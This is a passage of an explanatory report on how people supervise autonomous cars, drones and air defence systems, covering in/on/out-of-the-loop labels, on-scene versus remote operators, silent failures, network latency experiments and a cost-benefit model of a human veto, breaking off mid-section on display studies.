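# Human control of autonomous vehicles and weapons: on-scene operators, remote supervisors and the cost of speed

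## What it means for a person to control an autonomous machine

Controlling an autonomous machine means starting, watching, correcting and stopping a machine that otherwise acts by itself. Such machines include self-driving cars, drones, mobile robots, and air defence systems that track and fire at incoming aircraft and missiles. The person in control may sit inside the machine or follow it on a screen from another country. Sometimes the radio link to a remote operator fails and nobody controls the machine.

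The human's job can vary widely even within one company. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in the United States, announced in April that its cars had begun to drive themselves in London with trained specialists at the wheel. These specialists, or safety drivers, can see the road, feel the car brake and take over at any moment. Three months earlier, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car had stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car's software sent a prompt to a remote assistance centre: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, more than a thousand miles away, replied "No". The car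 then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

The agent in Novi had some control, since the car waited for the agent's answer before it moved, but only over the one question the software had selected. The safety driver in London can act on anything he or she notices. Being present does not guarantee that a person will respond correctly, however. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin, although their drivers were there to see its lights.

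Regulators tend to treat having a safety driver on board as the more cautious arrangement. California has opened its roads to heavy self-driving trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), but manufacturers must begin with a safety driver on board (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). A report on remote assistance by the Office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, concludes that a car without a safety driver needs much stricter remote safeguards than a car with one.

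### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials usually describe these arrangements in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) cites a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A third position, "on the loop", came later, and in 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch defined all three for weapons. Its definitions apply to other machines with little change. A person is *in the loop* when the machine waits for that person's approval before taking a given action. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can approve or stop the action once the machine has started.

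Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on the action in question. For example, a pilot may follow an attack drone on a map as it flies a programmed route, with the ability to call it back. The pilot is then on the loop for navigation. If the drone cannot attack until the pilot confirms the target, the pilot is in the loop for target choice. In the last seconds, software steers the drone onto the target, which engineers call terminal guidance. If the design has no abort command, or jamming has cut the link, the pilot is out of the loop for stopping the attack. Calling this drone a "human-in-the-loop weapon" therefore describes only how its target is chosen.

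DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Department of Defense should stop describing people as in, on or out of the loop, because the description depends on what one includes in the loop. He gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering the car and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and following distance. He sees the same problem with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. The fighter pilot will "call plays" for it, which might put the pilot in the loop or on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, would count a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

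This is a good objection to labels for whole machines, but it is much weaker against a label for a single action. The driver with cruise control steers by hand and is on the loop for speed, so labeling each action separately removes the difficulty. DiNapoli's other complaint, that the label sets no standard for the quality of the person's involvement, is harder to answer. An operator who approves every target after a one-second glance is still in the loop. DiNapoli wants the department to adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard instead, but that phrase also needs defining, and the natural way to define it is to ask what the person has to do.

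### The supervisor's four tasks

A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do, and intervene before harm is done. These tasks roughly follow a standard model in human-factors research, whose stages are sensing, conscious perception, decision and response. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) applies that model to people who operate cars remotely.

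The four tasks are easy to mistake for one because a good driver does them all in about a second. Suppose a faulty brake makes a car pull slightly to the left whenever it slows down. The driver first notices the drift. Diagnosing it takes longer, because a side wind, a sloping road or a deliberate swerve around a pothole would feel much the same. The driver then has to decide whether to take over, which is not always the right choice because suddenly grabbing the wheel has its own dangers. Finally, the correction has to reach the wheels in time.

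A person can fail at any one of these tasks and do the others well, and a person and a machine can divide them. In Austin the software handled the noticing by flagging the bus as doubtful, and left the diagnosis to the agent, who got it wrong. The decision formally stayed with the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the remote staff's input as advice that the driving system can use or reject.

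Distance can make it impossible for a person to intervene in time. *Space Telerobotics* (Fong, Zumbado and colleagues, 2013) places the control of remote robots on a scale from manual to supervisory. In manual control, the operator moves the robot's actuators directly, as with a joystick. In supervisory control, the operator sends occasional commands, monitors the results and steps in only when necessary. NASA's teams used supervisory control for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, sending a daily batch of commands, because a signal can take tens of minutes to get to Mars and back. A team could notice a slipping wheel, diagnose the problem and decide what to do, but still be too late. The team was in the loop for the day's plan but not for the slipping wheel.

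Shi and colleagues point out that people monitor effectively only when they know what they are supposed to detect. The engineering term "system failure" is too narrow to cover every fault a supervisor should watch for, because it refers to a malfunction that keeps the automation from doing its part reliably. A machine with every component in working order can still do the wrong thing. It may act on the wrong object, as when a warehouse robot picks up the wrong crate or a missile battery fires at a friendly aircraft. It may do the right thing in the wrong place, or carry out the correct task unsafely, for instance by passing within a hand's breadth of a cyclist. It may also continue when the task should stop, like a car that drives on with someone caught underneath.

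Some of these faults are easier to see than others. Unsafe driving tends to show in the machine's motion, so a passenger can feel it without knowing the route. A machine heading for the wrong object can move smoothly, so only someone who knows which object is correct will notice. That person may well be the remote supervisor, who has the mission plan on screen, rather than the soldier standing next to the launcher.

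### On the scene and at a distance

An *on-scene operator* is a person in or near the machine who perceives it and its surroundings directly. A *remote supervisor* knows the machine's situation only through transmitted sensor data. The distinction depends on what the person perceives, not on where the controls are. The official vocabulary for cars can mislead on this point. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference from the engineering association SAE International, calls a person a "remote driver" even if they are standing beside the car and parking it by holding down a button on the key fob. In this report's terms, that person is an on-scene operator, because they can see with the naked eye a dog running into the car's path and release the button to stop the car.

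Remote supervisors of cars do two jobs. In *remote assistance*, the person sends information or advice to a car that keeps driving itself. One of SAE International's examples is a car that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. In *remote driving*, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time.

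Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving more sharply, by where the person's input enters the car's software. Driving software works in three stages: it senses (builds a picture of the surroundings), plans (chooses a manoeuvre and a path) and acts (moves the steering, throttle and brakes). Input to the sensing or planning stage is remote assistance, while input that goes directly to the acting stage is remote driving, whatever equipment the person uses. Someone who turns a steering wheel to show the car a way round an obstacle is still assisting if the car treats the movement as information about the scene and plans its own path. The safety engineer Koopman (2026) questions how much the distinction matters, arguing in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever their operators call them.

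A remote driver must watch the road continuously, like any driver. According to Shi and colleagues, a remote assistant does not have to watch at all while the car stays within the conditions it was designed for, unless the assistant's advice sends the car somewhere its own software would not have gone. An assistant who tells the car to disregard an object may have disabled the car's protection against hitting it, so the assistant has to keep watching until the car is clear.

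A person's role also depends on how much the car can do alone. SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere a human could drive), and Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for supervision. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under defined conditions. The person may stop watching the road but must take over after an alert, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds to give them time. At Level 4 the system does not need a human to take over when something goes wrong. Waymo classes its taxis as Level 4.

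At Level 3, the person must respond to an alert, and also to a fault that is plain without one. If a front tyre bursts, SAE International expects the person to feel the car pull to one side and take over, even if the system has issued no alert. It does not expect the person to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror. In the September revision of the standard, SAE International (2026) added an "evident vehicle malfunction" to the short description of Level 3, next to the alert. A burst tyre is evident to somebody sitting in the car, but somebody supervising it from a desk would not feel the pull unless the desk had been designed to reproduce it.

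A Level 4 car that cannot continue its trip must bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state meant to lower the risk of a crash. It may park on the hard shoulder or stop in the middle of the lane. Despite the name, the manoeuvre does not always minimise risk. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a study of such stops, describes many incidents in which police or fire crews had to contact the company's remote staff or disable the car by hand. The car makes the stop only after its own software detects a problem.

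### Silent failures

A *silent failure* is a fault that the machine does not detect and so does not report. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, contrasts it with familiar, visible software failures, such as a program crashing or a sensor disconnecting. In a silent failure, the system keeps running normally even though its picture of the world has become unsafe to rely on. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of displays for drivers, notes that failures in automated driving can also begin in the choice of manoeuvre or in the control of the vehicle.

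A car that calls a remote human only when its software is unsure will not get help with every scene it misreads, because the software can give a wrong reading a high confidence score. Suppose that the software scores each scene and sends a request whenever the score falls below some threshold. Over 1,000 scenes it misreads 10. Six of the misread scenes get low scores, and so do 50 scenes that the software has read correctly, so the remote staff receive 56 requests. Even if they answer every request perfectly, no human will look at the other four misread scenes. The log will not show that anything is missing, because it contains only the 56 requests. A higher threshold would catch some of the four, but it would also produce many more needless requests. It would not catch a misreading to which the software had given full confidence, and there is no reason to think such misreadings impossible,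 since the score comes from the same sensors and the same model that produced the misreading.

In Austin, the software correctly flagged the bus and prompted the agent in Novi, who gave the wrong answer. The failure would have been silent if the software had classed the bus as a parked lorry with a high confidence score, because the agent would then have received no prompt.

Only something other than the faulty process can catch a silent failure, though it can be a second machine. In one example from SAE International's standard, a Level 4 car detects that a bad brake is pulling it sideways, corrects its course and comes to a stop, so a fault that might have been silent is reported. But from Level 3 upwards the standard leaves the automated system to monitor its own driving, and a system cannot report an error that all of its checks have missed. Catching that error requires a person who watches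 without waiting for a request. Remote staff could do this in principle, and Shi and colleagues allow for a "proactive" assistant who spots a defect and switches the car off. Waymo, however, states that its remote assistance staff do not continuously monitor its cars and respond only to requests that the cars initiate. A safety driver is supposed to watch continuously.

It matters a good deal where the person is and what they are doing when the fault begins. When does a person on the scene notice faulty behaviour sooner than a remote supervisor? And what are the disadvantages of human supervision when a machine must act within seconds, as an air defence system often must?

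Very different kinds of evidence bear on these questions. A timing model shows which delays add up between a fault and its correction, but not how long each one lasts in practice. Controlled experiments can measure the delays, usually with volunteers who suspect that something is about to happen. Robotaxi fleet records come from real streets, but they are most complete for events that somebody flagged. Accident investigations reconstruct a failure almost second by second but provide little information about faults that a supervisor caught in time. For weapons, there are combat records, which are patchy and often secret, and a long debate, partly written into rules, about which decisions a person should make even when the machine is faster.

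## Why distance slows the detection of faults, and when it does not

When a remotely supervised machine goes wrong, nine things have to happen before a correction takes effect. A camera or other sensor captures the scene, software encodes the picture, a network transmits it and a screen displays it. The supervisor has to be paying attention, recognise the fault and decide what to do. Then the command travels back, and motors turn the wheel or apply the brake. The correction prevents harm only if these steps together take less time than passes between the start of the fault and the damage.

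*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a study of drivers who take back control from a partly automated car, makes a similar calculation from a different starting point. Its time budget is the time left before a collision when the car asks the driver to take over. The takeover time runs from that request to the driver's first conscious action, and the rest of the budget is a buffer for braking or changing lane. A fixed budget of seven seconds was often too short for safety and comfort, especially in complex conditions. In a silent failure nobody receives a request, so the budget has to be measured from the fault itself, and any time the person spends looking elsewhere uses up part of it.

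### Where the delay comes from

Engineers use the word *latency* for the part of the total delay that comes from the equipment, either between an event and its appearance on the remote screen or between a command and its effect. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both delays on a remotely driven car in Luxembourg. They fixed motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and the car's. When the car's wheel began to turn, a small light came on in front of the car's camera, and a light sensor on the operator's monitor registered when the light appeared on the screen. Over a 5G phone network, the command took 306 milliseconds (ms) on average to move the car's wheel, and the picture took 193 ms to come back, about half a second in total.

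| Step | Remote driver in Luxembourg | Person at the car's own wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing (camera) | about 120 ms | none |
| Encoding and preparing the picture | about 39 ms | none |
| Transmission | about 15 ms | none |
| Decoding and display | about 19 ms | none |
| Attention | no upper limit | no upper limit |
| Recognition | longer, with fewer cues | shorter, if the fault can be seen or felt |
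| Decision | much the same | much the same |
| Return of the command | about 35 ms | none |
| Actuation (moving the car's wheel) | about 270 ms | none |

Provost and colleagues could not measure the camera or actuation delays directly, so they calculated them by subtracting the other steps from the total. The person in the car has no actuation delay because the measurement ends when the car's steering wheel starts to move, and that person is already holding it. Someone standing beside a robot with only a stop button would still have to wait for the robot's electronics. Both people also have to wait for the tyres and brakes to act.

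Distance accounts for very little of this half second. The operator sat in a building near the parked car, and the network took about 25 ms for both directions, while the camera and the actuation took nearly 400 ms. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, by Cauchi, Solida and colleagues in Modena (2026), found much the same for the picture alone. Their camera, video software and screen took 150 to 160 ms in the laboratory. A roadside radio link would add 2 or 3 ms, and a 5G link 18 to 20 ms. They call the total "end-to-end" and judge it good enough for remote driving, but it leaves out the time a command takes to reach the car. If their car responded to commands as slowly as the one in Luxembourg, their full delay would also be close to half a second. A faster camera might therefore help a remote driver more than a closer office would.

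An ocean between a vehicle and its remote staff adds delay. Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that average one-way latency is 150 ms for its remote staff in the United States and 250 ms for those in the Philippines. The company argued that network infrastructure matters more than distance, and the senator's office replied that these figures undermine the argument. Light takes about 55 ms to travel through glass fibre from California to the Philippines, so distance explains perhaps half of the extra 100 ms, and the rest must come from routing and equipment.

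Average delays also hide the longest ones. May Mobility, another self-driving company, reported delays of 100 to 140 ms on average but 500 ms at worst. In Modena, the share of 5G packets that arrived fell to about 90% in some dense streets. The connection also had gaps on parts of the route, and there is no upper limit on the transmission delay while the connection is down.

A car travelling at 25 mph covers 11.2 metres per second. If the link to its remote supervisor has a delay of 250 ms in each direction, the supervisor sees a hazard a quarter of a second late, and the command to brake takes another quarter of a second to reach the car. The car travels 5.6 metres in that half second, which is more than the length of most cars. If the supervisor also takes a second to react, the car travels another 11.2 metres, but a driver in the car would need that second too.

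The 5.6 metres matter only if the car is relying on the supervisor to stop it. A robotaxi that brakes by itself loses no distance to the lag, however slow its link. This may be one reason that no research or federal standard has, according to the senator's office, identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. For remote driving, the office cites research that says latency becomes dangerous at 300 ms. Driving slowly limits the loss, since halving the speed halves the distance travelled during the lag. Vay, which delivers rental cars in Las Vegas by remote driving, says it measures the lag on its connection and sets the cars' maximum speed to suit (Koopman, *Vay deployment of tele-driven cars*, 2024).

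Half a second is also small next to the time a person may need to understand an unfamiliar scene. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes field trials in which semi-autonomous vehicles called a remote operator for help on several kinds of terrain. Operators needed about 29 seconds to grasp the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, and 162 seconds when it could not identify the problem. A car at 25 mph would travel 1.8 kilometres in 162 seconds, so such help suits only a car that has stopped or can safely carry on alone. These were not road cars, and the figures should not be applied to a robotaxi centre. But they suggest that most of a remote supervisor's delay is human, and that operators spend much of it working out why the vehicle called.

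The vehicle in those trials did call, which a car with a silent failure would not do. In an earlier post, *AV Safety with a Telepresent Driver or Remote Safety Operator* (2022), Koopman objects that a road test that relies on such calls assumes the car can recognise trouble, which is what the test is supposed to check.

### What the screen leaves out

Remote operators take longer to recognise faults partly because a video link drops many of the cues that people use to notice them. A driver feels the pull of the wheel, the push of the seat and the friction of the tyres on the road. Mutzenich and colleagues report that remote drivers find it hard to judge speed without these sensations. Ships' crews often switch off the autopilot in rough seas and steer by hand to feel the vessel move, which a remote operator cannot do. Koopman's examples of such cues include an unusual vibration and a strange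 noise from the vehicle, either of which a person on board might notice without looking for it.

The remote supervisor may also fail to hear an approaching siren, because some links carry no sound. Others carry sound of poorer quality, which the supervisor must hear over the noise of the control room. Distance is also harder to judge, because people rely partly on motion parallax, the way near objects seem to shift faster than far ones as the viewer moves, and a forward-facing camera conveys less of it.

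A remote operator also sees only part of the scene and can easily forget which part, a mistake that someone walking behind the robot could hardly make. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, one operator turned his robot's camera to look at something more closely and forgot to turn it back. He drove the robot into the crowd because he thought he was looking straight ahead when the camera was pointing 90 degrees to the left.

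A remote assistant who "drops in" on a vehicle, as Mutzenich and colleagues put it, has also missed everything that happened before the call. A safety driver who has been watching knows that the cyclist now hidden behind a van was there five seconds ago. The remote assistant has to start from nothing to build *situation awareness*, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

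Drone pilots have a similar problem. In *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Williams (2008) compared what pilots can sense in a cockpit with what they can sense at a ground station. Unless designers add artificial sensors, the pilot on the ground cannot hear the engine, feel turbulence or feel the air pushing on the controls. Williams concluded that this makes abnormal events harder to recognise and diagnose. One reason is that the senses reinforce each other. For example, people see a faint flickering light more easily when a sound accompanies it.

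These bodily cues give a person on board some advantage in noticing a sudden lurch, but may give none in noticing a slow drift. *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* (Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman, 2011) reviewed the evidence on whether flight simulators need to move. People feel a jolt wherever their attention is, but they have to look at an instrument to read it. In FAA experiments, pilots responded more slowly to an engine failure when the simulator's motion was off, even though they knew the failure was coming. But the delay was too small to make their control inputs less effective, and a seat on a vibrating floor alerted them as well as full motion did. The body also reliably registers only the onset of a force. In a long, gradual turn the sensation fades, so flying instructors teach pilots to trust their instruments over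 what they feel.

The success of the vibrating seat also suggests that designers can restore some of the missing cues. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) cites work in which warnings that combined sight, sound and touch led to better takeovers than warnings through any single channel, and other work in which vibrating wearables alerted remote drone operators to obstacles. But such a device conveys only what somebody thought to measure, so a desk that reproduces the pull of a burst tyre will not convey the smell of an overheating brake. Each added signal also gives the operator more to process, and Mutzenich and colleagues warn that extra cues may overload the operator.

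### What the remote supervisor gains

A remote supervisor can also know things that a person in the car does not. Vehicle sensors can detect what human eyes cannot, and a control desk can show the views ahead, behind and from above together. Some remote-operation software lets the operator replay the video, sound and data from the minutes before a call, which a safety driver who looked away cannot do. The replay gives the operator part of the history they missed.

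Supervisors in a control centre can also watch many vehicles at once. If ten cars stop at the same junction, a supervisor may notice the pattern and suspect a closed road or a map error, whereas a safety driver in one of the cars would see only a single unexplained stop. The supervisor can then send one instruction to all ten cars. Supervisors can also ask a colleague for a second opinion or hand a passenger's call to someone else.

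Distance also keeps supervisors physically safe, so the supervisor of a bomb-disposal robot can keep watching when a person next to it would have to take cover. But according to Mutzenich and colleagues, some remote operators say the work feels like a game, and people who are in no danger themselves may underestimate the risk to those at the scene.

Most of these advantages, such as being able to watch a 20-second replay, help with diagnosis and take time to use. They help a great deal when a car is waiting at the kerb but hardly at all when it is about to hit something.

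### When a human veto pays

Letting a person veto a machine's actions can prevent wrong ones, but it also delays right ones, and the person will sometimes block a right one by mistake. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a criterion based on expected value, which weights each gain or loss by its probability. Using it to decide whether a human or an automatic system should detect failures requires knowing how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how likely a failure is, and the value of right and wrong decisions.

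The same reasoning gives a simple rule for a veto. Both the rule and the numbers below are illustrations, not measurements. The veto pays when

p·c·H > (1 − p)·f·B + D

On the left, p is the chance that the machine's action is wrong, c is the chance that the person catches a wrong action in time, and H is the harm avoided by catching it. On the right, f is the share of good actions that the person stops, B is the loss from each of those stops, and D is the loss from the delay that the veto adds to every action. H, B and D must be in the same unit.

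Suppose 2% of the machine's actions are wrong (p = 0.02) and catching one prevents 100 units of harm (H = 100). The person wrongly stops 5% of the good actions (f = 0.05), losing 5 units of benefit each time (B = 5), and the delay does 0.3 units of harm per action (D = 0.3). The right-hand side is then 0.98 × 0.05 × 5 + 0.3 = 0.545. If the person catches 60% of the wrong actions, the veto prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2 units of harm per action and is worth having. At a catch rate of 20% it prevents only 0.4 units, and the machine would do better without it. The veto breaks even at a catch rate of about 27%.

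Distance matters here mainly because it affects c. Even if the machine stays the same, a veto that helps can stop helping if the supervisor gets the picture late, lacks a cue or is busy with another vehicle.

The form of the veto also matters. D applies to every action when the person is in the loop but is close to zero when the person is on the loop, where a catch rate of just over 12% would be enough in this example. But a person on the loop has less time to step in, so c will probably fall. Allowing more time to look raises both c and D. For an air defence crew with a missile on its way, a few seconds of delay can outweigh all the other terms combined.

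A better machine also weakens the case for the veto. With a catch rate of 60% and the other numbers unchanged, the veto does more harm than good once fewer than about 0.9% of the machine's actions are wrong. In practice, the catch rate would probably fall along with the error rate. Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that as a self-driving system matures, the supervisor has more difficulty keeping it safe. If so, a company that has halved its software's error rate cannot assume that its safety drivers are as useful as before.

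An average can be a poor guide when H is a death. A designer might accept a veto that loses a little on every ordinary action to prevent one catastrophe. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. But a veto with a very low catch rate is hard to defend on any criterion, because it offers little protection against the catastrophe.

### When presence does not help

Cutting half a second of latency changes the outcome only for some faults. Suppose a person on board needs 1.5 seconds to react to a fault and an equally alert remote supervisor needs 2. If the damage occurs within one second, both are too late, and if it takes a minute, both have plenty of time. The half second matters only when the damage occurs between 1.5 and 2 seconds after the fault begins. Better cues on board widen that interval by speeding recognition, but they don't help when damage occurs faster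 than anyone can react.

Pilots sit inside the machine they control, yet their reaction times to autopilot faults vary widely. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews experiments on these reactions going back to the 1960s. In one, 24 pilots faced several kinds of malfunction in a simulator. When the autopilot suddenly rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second, they took 1.1 to 4.9 seconds to respond. If the roll had continued at that rate, the slowest pilot's aircraft would have tipped by 60 degrees or more before any response. When the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level drifted slowly, the pilots took from 13 seconds to more than four minutes. The simulator did not move, which may have slowed their response to the sudden roll, but they would have felt little of a slow drift even in a moving aircraft.

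Some faults have no outward sign when they begin. In a 1968 experiment that Gawron describes, the autopilot sometimes stopped working during a simulated final approach. Pilots missed 39 of 216 such failures, but only 5 of 216 in which the autopilot instead pushed the aircraft off course by a quarter of a degree per second. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect the first kind of failure and 7.2 seconds to detect the second. Pilots who noticed a failure sometimes switched off the wrong part of the autopilot. A warning light reduced the number of misses, and it could do the same for a remote supervisor.

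A self-driving car's perception errors can be as hard to detect from the driver's seat as from a remote station. If the software mistakes a school bus for a parked lorry, a safety driver can see the bus but cannot see the mistake until the car fails to slow down. A remote supervisor whose screen shows how the software has classified each object might notice the error sooner, as might a safety driver with the same screen.

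Finally, being on the scene does not help an operator who is not paying attention. A safety driver looking at a phone may notice a fault no sooner than a remote assistant who has received no call, and later experiments have measured how readily people stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. Remote supervisors get bored too, and Koopman adds that anyone watching several cars will eventually have two that need help at once.

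The experiments that Gawron reviews give conflicting results on whether people detect faults better when they do some of the controlling themselves. In the laboratory, Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found that people who steered a moving target by hand detected faults faster and more accurately than people who only watched. Ephrath and Curry found the opposite with 15 professional pilots landing a simulator in zero visibility. The pilots were slower to detect faults in whatever they were controlling by hand, and the only faults they missed altogether were of that kind. Rouse suggested in 1981 that hands-on control helps when it provides cues to the fault and leaves the person enough spare attention to use them. That fits both results, since following a target on a screen is much easier than landing an aircraft in zero visibility. It also implies that keeping a safety driver's hands on the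 wheel helps fault detection most on an easy road and least in heavy traffic, where a fault would do the most damage.

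## Experiments on delay, camera views and noticing robot errors

Delay is the easiest part of remote control to study in a laboratory, because an experimenter can add it in exact amounts without changing anything else. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) added delay to a remotely controlled gripper that people used to pick up a small block. The delays were 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds, according to Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014) in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*. The volunteers could see the gripper directly, so only its response was delayed. The task took longer as the delay grew, and Sheridan and Ferrell found they could predict the time from measurements made without any delay.

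*Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reported that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next one. Each wait adds roughly the delay plus a reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, a task that takes 8 seconds without delay and needs four corrective movements would take about 8 + 4 × (3.2 + 0.2) = 21.6 seconds.

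Moving and waiting is slow, but it should be a good way to catch faults, since the operator checks the result of each command before giving another. If the gripper has closed on the wrong block, the operator will see this at the next pause. But the strategy only works if the surroundings don't change while the operator waits. In traffic, things like cyclists keep moving, so a remote driver has to keep steering by pictures that are already out of date.

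### How much delay a remote driver can take

*Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019) is a common source for the 300 ms danger point that Senator Markey's office cites for remote driving. In this simulator study, 28 people drove through several scenarios under different delays. Their driving was already worse at about 300 ms, and their confidence in remote driving fell during the study. Variable delay did not consistently make their driving worse. The study measured driving performance and perceived workload. It did not establish the delay at which remote driving becomes dangerous, or time how soon anyone noticed a fault.

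Later summaries can make the number look firmer. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2024), gives a scale of how well operators tolerate delay, which it credits to Zhang. Below 170 ms the effect is minor, and below 300 ms operators can adapt. Between 300 and 500 ms they struggle even at low speed, and above 700 ms they can hardly control the vehicle in time. A designer could easily read these bands as safety limits.

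It also matters which delay a study reports. A simulator usually applies the whole delay to the driver's commands and shows the picture immediately, while a real link delays both. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), which tested a remotely steered vehicle over a real wireless network, reports delays of about 100 ms from the operator to the vehicle and 300 ms back. The driver experiences the total of about 400 ms, so either figure alone would understate the delay.

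In two more recent experiments, the first measurable harm appeared at somewhat shorter delays. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten volunteers steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, at delays from 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. Scalp electrodes picked up a change at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, in brain rhythms that other researchers associate with mental workload, so the volunteers were apparently working harder before their steering got worse. Their speed hardly changed from 400 to 500 ms, and Chen and colleagues suggest 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay. That limit seems generous, because it marks where people stopped adjusting, and they were already driving less accurately by 300 ms.

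In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) had 29 students drive through simulated city streets with pedestrians, traffic lights and vehicles to overtake. Completion times, wrong turns and workload were not significantly worse with a delay of 150 ms than with one of 50 ms. There were three crashes at 150 ms and none at 50 ms. This difference was not significant either, but with so few drivers the experiment could easily have missed a real increase in crashes. In an earlier study of highway driving, Musicant and two other colleagues found clear deterioration only at 250 ms.

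The students also drove with a *predictive display*, which draws the car's estimated present position over the delayed picture. It did not help at 150 ms, where there were again three crashes, but it has helped at longer delays. In an experiment by Brudnak, summarised by Musicant and colleagues, a 500 ms delay cut driving speed by 30% and more than doubled the vehicle's deviation from its path. Adding a predictive display restored most of the speed and reduced the deviation by 35%. Such a display could also make faults harder for a supervisor to notice, because it draws where the car ought to be. If the car has begun to pull to one side, the drawing may look right until the delayed picture shows the change.

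The people in all these experiments were steering. For a supervisor who only watches, delay makes a fault appear on the screen a fraction of a second late, but it cannot cause oversteering. Faults are harder to detect once the supervisor gives a command, because a car that has failed to respond to a brake command looks, for the length of the delay, the same as one that has not yet received it. The supervisor has to wait at least that long before concluding that something is wrong, and longer if the delay varies.

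### When software steers instead of a person

People differ from one another and improve with practice, which makes the effect of delay harder to isolate. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, avoided this problem by using a program instead of a human driver. In their simulation, the program received the car's camera picture at the remote end, found the lane markings and sent back steering commands, with a target speed of 30 km/h. They ran the simulation 30 times under each of six conditions.

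| Delay added to the picture | Delay added to the commands | Total added | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | 100% |
| 75 ms | none | 75 ms | 93% |
| 150 ms | none | 150 ms | 50% |
| 225 ms | none | 225 ms | 37% |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 225 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 325 ms | 10% |

The system also had its own delay, so the picture was about 62 ms old even in the first condition and 211 ms old in the third. A car at 30 km/h travels about 1.8 metres in 211 ms. The program was therefore steering for a place the car had already left. The car turned too late, overshot, corrected too late in the other direction and began to weave, first in the bends.

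Khalil and Kwon rightly stress that delaying the commands makes matters worse even when the picture is no later than before. But the total delay seems to matter much more than where in the loop it falls. The fourth and fifth conditions have the same total delay, and the program finished 11 runs in the fourth and 9 in the fifth. Tracking errors can also mislead, because they are averaged only over the runs that finished. The car strayed less in the fifth condition than in the fourth because the worst runs had crashed and were left out of the average.

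None of these percentages applies to a human driver. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, which also used a simple controller in place of the operator in its simulations, says that such a controller cannot capture human prediction, adaptation or reaction delay. Prediction and adaptation should help a person do better than the program, though reaction delay should have the opposite effect. For example, the volunteers in Chen's experiment slowed down as the delay grew, which gave them more time for each correction. The simulation is good evidence of how delay makes steering unstable and how abruptly this can happen, but it had no human operator, so it cannot show whether a person would notice a fault.

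### Changing what the driver sees

*Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) reports a field trial in which 18 people, mostly students with little experience of remote driving, steered a car-sized electric vehicle round a course of cones about 40 metres long. Each person drove the course once with each of three displays. The first showed pictures from three cameras. The second showed only the points measured by a LiDAR, a laser scanner that records distances, as if from a camera seven metres above the vehicle. The third put a front camera picture next to an overhead LiDAR view.

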